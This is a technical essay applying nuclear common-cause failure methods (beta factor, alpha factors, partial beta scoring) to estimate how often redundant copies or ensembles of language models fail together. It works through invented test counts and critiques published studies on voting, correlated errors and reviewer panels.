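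| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The last period covers only four years, so the annual figures are the fairer comparison, and they fell tenfold. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become steadily harder and say it may need a new method.

Adding older data would fill the gap, but the added events would come from plants that may have been run quite differently. The database's maintainers have instead repeatedly chosen start dates that exclude earlier years with far more events. Their 2003 update used events from 1985 onwards, the 2005 update from 1991 and the 2009 update from 1997. As the counts shrink, the prior determines more of every estimate.

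### Why pump and valve factors do not carry over

The generic nuclear alpha factors are a poor starting point for an analyst with no data on copies. NRC analysts start from them for equipment with few recorded failures. The factors summarise how often causes such as wear, debris, faulty maintenance and bad installation disable one component or several, and none of these causes acts on a model's weights.

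The generic factors do not transfer well even between kinds of nuclear equipment. Ma and colleagues compared priors for separate types of component with the generic priors. The averages were 40 to 70 percent lower for pumps and generators, 20 to 100 percent higher for valves, and two to three times higher for strainers. If a strainer and a pump need different starting values, there is no reason to expect either value to suit a language model.

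Using the nuclear factors as a weak prior does not avoid the problem. Suppose a test of 200 inputs produces three single failures, one double and two triples. The counts alone give an α_3 of 0.33. The generic nuclear value is 0.0258, and a prior weighted as ten events lowers the estimate to (2 + 0.258)/16, or 0.14. The estimate from a small test would therefore depend largely on data from pumps and valves, and a large test would make the prior unnecessary.

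### Expert judgement

When there are no data, experts can estimate the parameters. The beta-factor model suits this best because it needs only one estimate. Kelly and Hemphill point out in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* (1988) that eliciting opinions takes money and effort, so asking each expert for one estimate is much more practical than asking for several. Models with more parameters can also require estimates that few people could give with any confidence, such as the fraction of failure events among eight copies that would involve exactly five.

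The beta factor is a single number, but estimates of it can still be very uncertain. If one expert puts it at 0.5 and another at 0.95, the first expects a second copy to prevent 50% of failures and the second expects it to prevent 5%. Experts may also have based their estimates on different randomness settings or kinds of task without realising that these differences matter.

Expert judgement can therefore support a starting value, or a decision that would be the same at either end of the experts' range. It is weak evidence that redundancy has made a system safer, because that claim depends on the part of the beta factor that experts know least about.

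### Scoring the design

Partial beta methods make such judgements more systematic by scoring features of the design. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reviews two versions, both from 1987. In the first, the analyst gives each of 19 defences a score between 0 and 1, where a low score means a strong defence, and multiplies the scores to get the beta factor. One strong defence can therefore make the beta factor low even if all the others are weak. If 18 defences score 0.99 and the last scores 0.1, the beta factor is only 0.083.

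The second version calculates the beta factor by summing scores for eight features and dividing by a constant. For hardware, the result can range from 0.001 to 0.3, limits chosen to match values in the literature. Shorthill and colleagues adapted the method to software as part of a programme at Idaho National Laboratory. They raised the upper limit to 0.999, gave diversity the most weight, and replaced the feature for physical separation with one for the similarity of the components' inputs. The software table has several grades between the two extremes, and the beta factor is the sum of the eight scores divided by 100,000.

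| Feature | Poorest defence | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 23,976 | 24 |
| Input similarity | 23,976 | 24 |
| Human-machine interface | 11,988 | 12 |
| Tests | 11,988 | 12 |
| Understanding | 7,992 | 8 |
| Analysis | 7,992 | 8 |
| Safety culture | 6,993 | 7 |
| Control | 4,995 | 5 |

Their case study is a reactor trip system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Eight processors run the same program, two in each of four divisions, and each division has its own sensors. The table gives a beta factor of 0.429 for the failure of all eight processors and 0.568 for the failure of the two in one division, which read the same sensors. The method lets a component belong to several groups and adds the groups' beta factors. Here the sum is 0.997, so 99.7 percent of a processor's software failures are shared with at least one other processor. An operator whose copies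 fall into overlapping groups, some with the same system prompt and others with the same database, could add beta factors in the same way. If the sum exceeds 1, the analyst has to scale the beta factors down.

Copies of one model that receive the same input would get the poorest score on the first two rows. Their beta factor would then be 0.48 with the best score on all the remaining rows and 0.999 with the poorest. This range is plausible but wide, and the value within it depends on matters such as safety culture that have little to do with whether two copies make the same mistake.

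The case study's table also gives a beta factor of 0.568 for the trip system's second set of processors, which run identical software on identical inputs. This seems too low, because it means that 43 percent of their software failures would affect only one processor. A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input, so nearly all these failures should coincide unless the processors differ in timing or stored data.

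The omission is more serious for a language model, because the table has no row for the randomness setting, which strongly affects how often copies fail together. Thorough testing also lowers the score, though it may only remove failures without making the remaining ones more independent. Partial beta methods can help an operator compare designs, and using them requires an analyst to write down why a group seems well or poorly defended. Their numbers are not estimates, because nobody has checked them against joint failures of language models.

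### Bounds on the alpha factors

Troffaes and colleagues examine how much estimates depend on the prior when data are scarce. In their example, the analyst expects a group of four components to have alpha factors of 0.950, 0.030, 0.015 and 0.005. The record holds 36 failure events, of which 35 are single failures and one is a double. With a prior based on these values and worth ten events, the estimate of α_4, the chance that a failure event takes out the whole group, is about 0.001. With a prior worth four events that treats failures of one, two, three and four components as equally likely, the same data give an estimate of 0.025, more than twenty times as high.

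Troffaes and colleagues propose updating a set of priors and reporting the lowest and highest results. The analyst sets a range for *s* as well as for the expected values, and they find 1 to 10 reasonable for *s*. To set the upper end, the analyst asks how many single failures would persuade them to halve their highest estimate for multiple failures. To set the lower end, they ask how many multiple failures would persuade them to halve their lowest estimate for single failures. With the original expected values and this range for *s*, α_4 lies between 0.00014 and 0.0011.

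That interval excludes the 0.025 from the other prior because it still relies on the expected value of 0.005. The width of the bounds depends on how much uncertainty the analyst admits. An analyst who knows nothing about how copies fail should let each expected value range from 0 to 1. With *s* at 10, the gap between the bounds on any alpha factor is then 10/(N + 10). The gap is 1 with no recorded events, as it should be when the analyst knows nothing, and 0.14 with 60 events. The method shows how much of an answer came from the prior, though it cannot replace missing data.

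### Running one model repeatedly on the same inputs

An analyst can get the missing counts by running the model repeatedly on the same inputs, which takes little effort and has no equivalent for a pump. The test should use the system prompt, tools and randomness setting of the real deployment, and its inputs should be drawn from the tasks the group will face, with near-duplicates removed. The analyst runs each input at least as many times as the group has copies. Every run needs its own random draw and a fresh context, with no stored answers from earlier runs. If the task involves changing files or sending messages, the environment must also be reset before each run.

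The analyst should record the number of failures on each input as well as the total.

Impact vectors are useful for answers that are hard to grade. Suppose two of three copies are plainly wrong and the grader thinks the third has an even chance of being wrong. The input then adds half an event to n_2 and half to n_3. If all three copies instead give the same doubtful answer, they are either all right or all wrong, so the vector should put 0.5 on no failures and 0.5 on three. Treating the three grades as independent would put only 0.125 on three failures and understate the dependence.

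An analyst who runs an input more times than the group has copies can better estimate the probability that all *m* copies fail on it. If *k* of *r* runs fail, the estimate is the fraction of possible sets of *m* runs in which every run failed, C(*k*, *m*)/C(*r*, *m*). For example, six failures in ten runs give 20/120, or 0.17, for three copies. Cubing the observed failure fraction of 0.6 gives 0.22. This method overestimates the probability on average because the observed fraction varies by chance.

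The analyst can save money by testing in two stages, first running many inputs a few times each, then rerunning those that produced a failure perhaps 100 times each to estimate *p*. The second stage should also include a random sample of the inputs that produced no failure, since an input with a *p* of 0.1 passes all of three runs 73 percent of the time. The estimates of *p* should come only from the new runs, because the first runs overstate the failure rate of inputs that were selected for having failed.

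### An invented test of 2,000 inputs

Suppose an analyst gives each of 2,000 inputs to three copies of one model. All three copies are right on 1,940 inputs. Exactly one copy fails on 30 inputs, exactly two fail on 12, and all three fail on 18.

The copies gave 30 + 24 + 54 = 108 wrong answers out of 6,000, so Q_t is 0.018. At least one copy failed on 60 inputs, so the alpha factors are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Kelly and Hemphill estimate the multiple Greek letter parameters by counting failed components. β is the fraction of all failures that occur in events of size two or more, and γ is the fraction of those failures that occur in events of size three or more. The usual conversion from non-staggered alpha factors gives the same values.

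| Parameter | Calculation | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_t | 108/6,000 | 0.018 | 0.013 to 0.023 |
| α_1 | 30/60 | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| α_2 | 12/60 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| α_3 | 18/60 | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| β, multiple Greek letter | 78/108 | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| γ, multiple Greek letter | 54/78 | 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.85 |

Each interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, with an input as the unit of observation. If the analyst instead treated the 6,000 answers as independent, the interval for Q_t would run from 0.015 to 0.021, which is a third too narrow.

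The same mistake is easy to make with β and γ. Kelly and Hemphill quote Bayesian versions of their estimators that add one to the numerator and two to the denominator of each ratio. Here they give 79/110 and 55/80, almost the same as before. But these formulas treat the 78 failures behind γ as separate observations, although they came from only 30 inputs, so the resulting interval for γ would be about a third too narrow.

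Even with 2,000 inputs, the shared fraction is uncertain, because only the 60 inputs with a failure provide evidence about it. A model that failed less often would make the same test less informative about dependence. If Q_t were a tenth as high, the analyst would need about 20,000 inputs to see as many failures.

The choice of prior matters less with a sample of this size. With a prior worth ten events and no restriction on the expected values, the bounds on α_3 are 18/70 and 28/70, or 0.26 and 0.40. These bounds cover only the choice of prior, and sampling error adds further uncertainty. The generic nuclear factors, by contrast, would have given a probability of 0.0013 that all three copies fail, about a seventh of the 0.009 found in the test.

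Kelly and Hemphill compared estimators by simulating failures at dissimilar plants, since real events were too scarce to show which was most accurate. The beta-factor method tended to overestimate the true probability, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. The binomial failure rate model did best when common-cause failures were extremely rare, but its estimates could be too low when components did not fail in the way it assumes. When every size of event had occurred at least once, estimating each probability directly from its count worked best and was easy to do. The 2,000-input test meets that condition.

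Before using the results, the analyst should read the 18 triple failures. An error in the answer key can make correct copies look as though they all failed together, which inflates the count that matters most. If the key were wrong on ten of these inputs, only eight triple failures would be real, α_3 would fall from 0.30 to 0.16, and Q_t would fall from 0.018 to 0.013.

### More runs are not more inputs

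It is cheaper to rerun an input than to find and grade a new one, so analysts will be tempted to enlarge a test that way. If each input gets *r* runs and the correlation between runs on the same input is ρ, the variance of the estimated failure rate is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (*r* − 1)ρ.

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. A test with ten runs on each of 200 inputs therefore produces 2,000 answers, but the resulting estimate of Q_t is only as precise as one from 364 independent answers. In the 2,000-input test, ρ is 0.60, so the factor for three runs is 2.2.

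At a correlation of 0.5, going from one run to ten on the same 200 inputs cuts the variance by 45 percent, and even unlimited runs would cut it by only half. Ten times as many inputs would cut it by 90 percent. Repeated runs are useful for learning how *p* is distributed, but new inputs are better for almost everything else.

### When no joint failure appears

If the 2,000 inputs had produced no joint failure, the analyst could claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate *q* is below 3/2,000, or 0.0015. This is because the chance of seeing no joint failure in *n* inputs is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which drops to 5 percent when *q* is about 3/*n*. The analyst could not claim that the rate is zero or that the copies are independent. Three independent copies with a Q_t of 0.018 would all fail on about six inputs in a million, and lowering the bound to that rate would require about half a million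 inputs without a joint failure.

Here too, *n* is the number of inputs. A misconception that affects one input in 10,000 has an 18 percent chance of appearing in a test of 2,000 inputs. If it affects none of those inputs, running each one 1,000 times will not reveal it.

### Inputs that differ from real use

The parameters depend on both the model and the mix of inputs. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 test inputs were about tax and produced 12 of the 18 triple failures. The triple-failure rate is then 6 percent on tax questions and 0.33 percent on the rest. If 40 percent of users' questions are about tax, the overall rate will be 2.6 percent, nearly three times the 0.9 percent in the test.

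An analyst who knows the mix of inputs in real use can reweight the test results to match it, much as nuclear analysts use applicability factors to adapt industry data to one plant. Unlike applicability factors, these weights apply to successes and single failures as well as joint failures, so they do not distort the ratios between them. Reweighting cannot account for kinds of input that the test left out. It also fails if the developer trained the model on the test questions, since the copies may then answer them better than similar questions from users.

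Rates measured in ordinary use do not apply when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure. An attacker who finds one input with a *p* of 1 can send it to every copy, however rare such inputs are.

### One set of weights is one product of training

All of the analyst's runs test the same weights. This is a strength when the claim is about the model now in service, because the data come from that model itself, whereas a nuclear analyst usually has to rely on data from pumps at other plants.

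Testing only one version becomes a limitation when the analyst wants to estimate the failure rate of the next one. Training involves chance and many choices by the developer, so another round might leave the model with different systematic errors. The sample size for this estimate is the number of versions tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that all three copies fail together on 0.4, 0.9, 0.5, 1.6 and 0.6 percent of inputs in five successive versions. The average is 0.8 percent, but a rough 95 percent range for a sixth version extends up to 2.3 percent. The 2,000-input test of a single version gave a rate of 0.9 percent with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.3 percent, but that interval does not account for variation between versions.

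An operator who relies on measured parameters should repeat the test after any change to the weights and after any substantial change to the system prompt or tools. A smaller test may be enough to show that the old values no longer hold. If a developer can replace the weights without telling its customers, the operator also needs a way to find out.

### Whether estimation is possible at all

Some people doubt that the parameters can be estimated without an operating record. *Common Cause Failure*, an unsigned web page on AI in nuclear safety, goes furthest. It says the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor methods "have no LLM equivalent", because they need historical failure data for similar equipment and no such data exist for a language model's reasoning errors. It recommends giving no credit for redundancy among AI agents, treating them all as a single adviser, and relying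 on human oversight as the independent barrier.

Specialists in nuclear software have made similar but narrower complaints, which carry more authority than an anonymous page. Shorthill and colleagues say that far less data exist for common-cause failures of software than for those of analog equipment. Bao and colleagues found no consensus method for modelling the reliability of digital systems' software in nuclear plants. Both groups were writing about conventional control programs, and they saw the shortage as a reason to develop substitutes rather than abandon estimation.

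The alpha-factor parameters can be estimated from repeated runs of the model, for a given set of weights and a known mix of inputs. The formula uses only counts of how many components failed in each event, and the runs produce these counts directly. The sceptical argument is wrong in this case because it depends on failure data being historical.

An operator can measure how often two different models fail together by running both on the same inputs and counting the joint failures, just as with two copies of one model. The page's further objection, that nobody has a method for working out how much shared training data contributes to these failures, may be true, but the operator does not need to know that to count them.

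The sceptics have a stronger case when failures are very rare. To support a claim of less than one joint failure in 100,000 demands, an analyst would need about 300,000 inputs with no joint failure among them. Running the copies that often is practical for short tasks, but it is much harder to collect 300,000 distinct inputs that resemble real use and to grade the answers accurately enough that errors in the answer key do not obscure the result. An operator who needs a rate that low and cannot run such a test would do better to treat the copies as a single adviser.

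## What has been measured in language models

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used a beta factor in estimating the reliability of a group of language models. They had no estimate of the factor's value, so they tried a range of values. The repeated runs in their hazard-statement test also provide some evidence about copies of one model.

### A beta factor for three different models

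The test used three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each model lists a substance's hazard statements, and a program keeps every statement that at least two of them list. An answer is correct only if it matches the official list exactly.

No model failed on the two of the nine substances that have a single hazard statement. On the other seven, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini failed in 7 of 69 usable runs, and Qwen failed in 30 of 70. Tunctürk and colleagues used these counts to calculate a range for each failure probability, assuming that 80 percent of real requests would concern substances with several statements. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the prior distribution but not sampling error.

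| Configuration | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, from the votes observed | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected the system against its weakest model, but it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. An operator choosing between a vote and a single model should therefore compare the vote with the best model available, not the average one.

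The calculated row was computed as if the models failed independently. To allow for shared causes, Tunctürk and colleagues count a fraction of the strongest model's failure probability as the probability that all three models fail together. They call this fraction γ, but it corresponds to the beta factor, not to the γ of the multiple Greek letter model. Raising the fraction from 0 to 1 increases the upper bound on the vote's failure probability only from 6.1 to 7.1 percent, if the program that counts the votes never fails.

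The small change does not mean that dependence is harmless. On the substances with several statements, the upper bounds on the three models' failure rates are 2.6, 12.9 and 43.7 percent. If the models fail independently, the vote fails 6.8 percent of the time, mostly because Gemini and Qwen fail together (0.129 × 0.437 = 5.6 percent). If the shared fraction is 1, all three models fail whenever GPT-5-mini does, which contributes 2.6 percent. This leaves fewer Gemini and Qwen failures to coincide by chance, so those coincidences contribute only 4.3 percent. The total is 6.9 percent, barely higher than under independence.

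The shared part therefore cannot exceed the failure rate of GPT-5-mini, the strongest model, because a cause that defeats all three models also defeats GPT-5-mini. The formula has no term for a cause that affects only Gemini and Qwen, so the sensitivity test leaves out the more dangerous possibility for these three models. If every Gemini failure coincided with a Qwen failure, the two would fail together 12.9 percent of the time instead of 5.6 percent, and the vote would fail whenever they did.

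Identical copies all have the same failure probability, and shared causes can account for all of it because the group has no stronger member to limit the shared part. The table applies the same formula to invented groups of three copies.

| Shared fraction | Three different models, upper bound | Copies that each fail 10% of the time | Copies that each fail 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
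| 0.5 | 6.5% | 5.8% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 10% | 1% |

The study found that the assumed fraction hardly affects the result for the three different models, but an analyst can't apply that finding to copies of one model. With copies, whether voting helps at all depends on the fraction, and the fraction matters more as the copies become more reliable.

### A voter that can fail

The program that combines the answers can also make mistakes. If it fails with probability *v*, and the models defeat a working vote with probability *P*, the system fails with probability

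*v* + (1 − *v*)*P*.

Adding more models cannot bring the system's failure rate below *v*, the failure rate of the voter. If the voter fails on 5 percent of demands, the three-model system fails on between 8.3 and 10.8 percent, hardly better than Gemini alone.

Voting helps copies of one model less, so their voter must be even more reliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that three copies decide by majority vote and each fails on 10 percent of tasks. If the copies fail independently, the group fails on 2.8 percent of tasks with a perfect voter, and the voter could fail on about 7 percent before the group did worse than one copy. If 90 percent of each copy's failures are shared, the group fails on 9.0 percent of tasks even with a perfect voter, and a voter that fails on just over 1 percent cancels the gain.

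Tunctürk and colleagues assumed values for *v*, but their experiment exposed a weakness in the voting rule. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. It failed to correct one, for acetone, because a server error had lost Gemini's answer. The rule then required the two remaining answers to agree, so it dropped a hazard statement that Qwen had omitted. With all three answers, it would have dropped the statement only if two models had omitted it. Operators should therefore test the voter with missing answers as well as with a full set.

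### The same runs read as copies

The ten runs of each model can stand in for ten copies that receive the same page. Qwen's ten runs on a given substance either all failed or all succeeded, so the correlation between them is 1. A vote among Qwen copies would have helped only if they had left out different statements from the same page, which is unlikely given Qwen's low randomness setting.

Gemini's seven failures came from ten runs on one substance. Three of those runs picked at random are all failures 29 percent of the time and include at least two failures 82 percent of the time. Each failed answer contained no hazard statements, so two failures out of three are enough to make the vote fail. A vote among three Gemini copies would therefore fail on this substance more often than one copy, which fails 70 percent of the time. Across all nine substances, the correlation between Gemini's runs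 is about 0.64.

GPT-5-mini made no errors in its 90 runs at default settings, so these runs give no information about whether its failures would be shared. They also do not show that the model is nearly perfect, because even if the nine substances were a random sample, a model that failed on 28 percent of substances would have a 5 percent chance of getting all nine right.

Tunctürk and colleagues note that the runs are not independent tests and put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. When they repeated the analysis with each substance as one observation, the range became 0.4 to 33.5 percent for GPT-5-mini and 4.8 to 40.7 percent for the vote. With ranges this wide, we cannot tell whether the vote performs differently from the best single model. The models may also have recalled some classifications from training rather than reading them from the page.

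### Questions that 67 models all got wrong

Chen's study of 67 models from 21 providers uses far more questions, but it mainly compares different models. The quantity of interest is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| MATH-Hard, harder problems of the same kind | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
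| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 0 |

Chen used data on pairs of models to predict the all-wrong rate on MATH-500, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The statistical model assumes that each language model has a hidden score on each question and fails when that score falls below a threshold. The scores are normally distributed and share one common component. With an estimated average correlation of 0.78 between hidden scores, the predicted all-wrong rate is 2.1 percent. The measured rate is 5.2 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Giving each pair its own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3 percent. Pairwise correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate, so a gap like this can occur even when the statistical model fits the pairs well.

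This calculation requires the correlation between the models' hidden scores. The ordinary correlation between their right and wrong answers is lower, at 0.53. Using it in the formula gives a prediction of 0.16 percent and makes the gap look 32-fold. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis and now warns against it.

The excess is uncertain because it depends on 17 questions. The 95 percent interval for the all-wrong rate is 3.0 to 8.1 percent, and the 90 percent interval for the ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate is 1.7 to 3.4. Errors in the answer key could also explain the excess. If they affected ten of the 17 questions, the remaining seven would give a rate of 2.1 percent, roughly what the correlations predict.

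Question format also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen took 79 of the science questions, removed the answer options and had a panel of five language models grade the replies. All the models then got the same 10 questions wrong, although at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. One likely reason is that some models in a large pool will guess the right option. Copies that guess at random would benefit in the same way, but copies that always prefer the same wrong option would not. A multiple-choice test is therefore not a reliable guide for an operator whose copies will write free answers.

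These results only loosely indicate how often copies of one model fail together. The best single model was wrong on 16.4 percent of the MATH-500 questions, and on about a third of those, all the other models were wrong too. Most copies of the best model would probably also fail on that third. On the other two-thirds, at least one different model was right, but results from different models don't show whether a second copy of the best model would have been. Copies could therefore share anywhere from about a third of their failures, if the second copy were always right on these questions, to all of them, if it were never right. Only repeated runs of the same model can narrow that range.

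### Correlation between runs of one model

In a smaller experiment, Chen sampled the single best model repeatedly and found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. If each copy fails on 15 percent of questions, a second copy fails on a question the first got wrong with probability 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.83, so it answers about 17 percent of those questions correctly. A different model with the same failure rate and a correlation of 0.42 would answer about 49 percent of them correctly.

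*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports lower correlations for business tasks that its system divides into small steps. The correlation between runs of one model is 0.42, and it falls to 0.18 when the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to 0.7.

| Source | Runs compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tunctürk and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, lowest randomness | 1 |
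| Tunctürk and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash, lowest randomness | about 0.64 |
| Chen | Best single model | 0.80 |
| Patel and colleagues | One model, before and after adding randomness | 0.42 and 0.18 |

The values for Qwen and Gemini come from the run counts, while the other two studies report theirs directly. The values vary too widely for an analyst to borrow one for a new system. Because the tasks, models and settings all differ, the table also can't show how much of the range is due to randomness.

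Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected data that could answer the question much better. They asked each of 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, asking every question five times. For each model, an analyst could count the questions with one, two, three, four or five wrong answers and use these counts as the numerators of the alpha factors for a group of five copies.

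Tieman and Markou publish failure correlations only for pairs of different models. For each question, they match each of one model's five answers with each of the other's, which gives up to 25 pairings. Among the pairings with at least one wrong answer, they find the share in which both models give the same wrong answer, then correct it for chance agreement. Calculating the uncorrected share for a single model, by matching each of its answers with its other answers to the same question, would measure how often two copies give the same wrong answer.

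Their same-model results instead come from 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or a title, which each model answered 50 times. They measured how far the answers differed in meaning on a scale where 0 indicates identical meaning. The average distance between answers from one model was 0.197, with individual models ranging from 0.134 to 0.273. The distance between different models ranged from 0.159 to 0.388, so copies of one model can differ about as much as some pairs of different models do. But these prompts have no correct answers, so the variation doesn't show whether copies would make the same mistakes.

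### The claim that a correlation of 0.99 is tolerable

Patel and colleagues argue that redundancy can make language models extremely reliable. Their system sends each small task to five models or runs, groups similar answers and picks the answer from the largest group. If no group is large enough, it draws more samples, up to 13. The target is 3.4 errors per million tasks, the Six Sigma standard from manufacturing.

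The basic calculation assumes independence. If each sample is wrong 5 percent of the time, a majority of five is wrong on 0.116 percent of tasks and a majority of 13 on about one task in a million. To allow for dependence, the January 2026 text offers this bound on the error rate:

(1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*,

where ρ is the correlation between two samples' errors, *p* is the error rate of one sample and *P* is the error rate of the vote if samples err independently. The formula works like a beta-factor model. With probability ρ the samples all succeed or fail together, and otherwise they behave independently.

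Patel and colleagues conclude from this that 11 samples with a 5 percent error rate can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This conclusion contradicts their own bound, as the figures for 13 samples show.

| Correlation | Errors per million under the bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 501 |
| 0.08 | 4,001 |
| 0.42 | 21,001 |
| 0.99 | 49,500 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the vote is practically no better than a single sample, which makes 50,000 errors per million. The mistake lies in the algebra. Setting the bound equal to the target and solving for ρ gives

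ρ = (0.0000034 − *P*) / (*p* − *P*),

whereas the paper's formula has *p* − 0.0000034 in the numerator, which yields one minus the correct answer. For 13 samples, the largest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005, not 0.99995. For the 11 samples in the paper's example, no positive correlation is tolerable, because 11 independent samples already make 5.8 errors per million.

The bound is also unsafe because it describes only one pattern of dependence, and other patterns can give higher or lower failure rates. Under the earlier invented beta distribution, with a failure rate of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.5, at least two of three copies fail on 0.84 percent of inputs, but the bound gives 0.51 percent. If the per-input failure probability follows a beta distribution with a mean of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.08, a majority of 13 copies fails on about 1,900 tasks per million, but the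 bound gives 4,001. Even the lower figure is more than 500 times the target.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 for models from different families, their most favourable case. With that correlation, their formula gives an error rate of 0.51 percent for five samples, yet they report 0.11 percent, almost exactly the rate for independent errors. Both figures could be right if wrong samples rarely gave the same wrong answer, as they assume, since scattered errors do not form a majority. They also concede that voting can't correct an error caused by a bias that all the samples share, which is the main concern with copies.

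### Changing the model

Replacing copies with different models reduces joint failure, but the benefit depends on which models an operator chooses. In Chen's matched comparison, three different models of similar accuracy did better than three samples of the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. This advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across the 60 ways of dividing the samples. On MATH-500, where different models' errors are more closely related, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

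When models of unequal accuracy voted together, the result was usually less accurate than the best model alone. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. The vote was on average 10 points less accurate on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. An operator whose best model is much better than the alternatives may therefore lose accuracy by mixing in other models, even though joint failures become less common.

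Buying from a different company also does little to ensure independence. On the easier mix, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On the hard test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Tieman and Markou looked for a better way to identify models that fail separately. They compressed pairs of answers to the open-ended prompts with a file-compression program, which saves more space when two texts have patterns in common. They then subtracted the result expected from scrambled versions of the same texts. Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure by this measure also shared fewer wrong answers on the benchmarks. The chance-corrected rate of shared wrong answers was 0.167 in the most similar band of pairs and 0.086 in the least similar.

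Differences in meaning did not predict shared failure, which stayed near 0.14 from the most similar pairs to the least similar. After controlling for the models' ability and for differences in meaning, the compression measure had a modest rank correlation of −0.22 with shared failure, averaged over the ten benchmarks. The study did not test whether groups chosen by this measure perform better. The measure could still help an operator shortlist models, but the operator would then need to check how often those models fail together on the intended tasks.

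### Changing the prompt or the information

Giving copies different instructions is easier than finding different models, but there is less evidence for it. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) tested panels of reviewers on synthetic proposals to change computer systems. A panel of copies of one model approved 21.0 percent of the unsafe proposals, compared with 0.3 percent for a panel of different models with specialised roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. With generic prompts instead of those roles, the panel of different models approved 14.8 percent.

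These results may overstate the benefit of diversity. The panel of copies used only a compact model, while the mixed panel could also draw on two frontier models, so part of the improvement may come from better reviewers. The specialised prompts also cut the rejection of safe proposals from 15.1 to 3.1 percent. Since both kinds of error fell, the results suggest that the prompts made individual reviewers more accurate, whether or not they made their errors more independent. The result for the copies is more informative. In a separate resampling exercise, He and Yu estimated that such a panel would approve 4.9 percent of unsafe proposals if its members' failures were independent and 21.0 percent if they were fully correlated, and the observed rate matched the second figure.

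Varying the model or prompt may not help when every copy reads the same false information. In the simulations for *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu corrupted one source of evidence and had three reviewers decide by majority. The panel approved the unsafe action in 97.3 percent of cases when three copies of one model read the corrupted source, and in 96.8 percent when three different models did. The approval rate was only 6.7 percent when three copies each read a separate source and one of those sources was corrupted. The reviewers also disagreed in 90.8 percent of cases instead of 25.8 percent, which would alert an operator to a problem.

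However, the simulated reviewers were random-number generators with preset chances of being misled, and changing the "model" changed little more than a label. The results follow from those settings and can't show whether a different real model would have noticed the false information. The simulated faults were also in the evidence, so the results don't show that separate sources would help with misconceptions in the weights, which every copy would share regardless of what it read.

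He and Yu have specified a test that could separate these effects in real models, but they report no results. The test contains 120 decisions, 80 of them unsafe. Each decision comes with three packages of evidence, any one of which is enough to judge the proposal. For each unsafe decision, one package is false. The test compares three copies of one model with three different models, first with every reviewer reading the false package and then with each reading a different package. Every combination is repeated five times.

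## Computing, checking and reporting the result

An analyst who has tested the copies directly can use those results instead of a correlation from another study. In the invented test of 2,000 inputs, exactly one of three copies failed on 30 inputs, exactly two failed on 12, and all three failed on 18. A single copy therefore failed on 1.8 percent of inputs on average, and the group's failure rates can be calculated from the same counts.

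### Results for three copies

The table compares the counted rates with three calculations. The beta-factor column uses 0.72, the fraction of a copy's failures that at least one other copy shared. The vote fails when two or more copies are wrong, assuming that the wrong copies make the same mistake.

| Outcome on one input | Counted | Independent copies | Beta factor of 0.72 | Alpha factors, non-staggered |
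|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.90% | 0.0006% | 1.30% | 0.90% |
| At least two fail, so the vote fails | 1.50% | 0.10% | 1.31% | 1.51% |
| At least one fails | 3.00% | 5.3% | 2.8% | 3.00% |

The vote fails on 1.5 percent of inputs. It prevents only a sixth of one copy's failures, at three times the running cost. The vote is right on all 30 inputs where only one copy fails, and a lone copy would have been wrong on about ten of them. It is wrong on all 12 inputs where two copies fail, and a lone copy would have been right on about four of those, so the net gain is six inputs in 2,000.

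Because the vote and the single copy faced the same inputs, the analyst can calculate an interval for the difference between them, roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Separate intervals would overlap, at about 1.0 to 2.0 percent for the vote and 1.3 to 2.3 percent for one copy, and could mislead a reader into thinking that voting had no measurable benefit.

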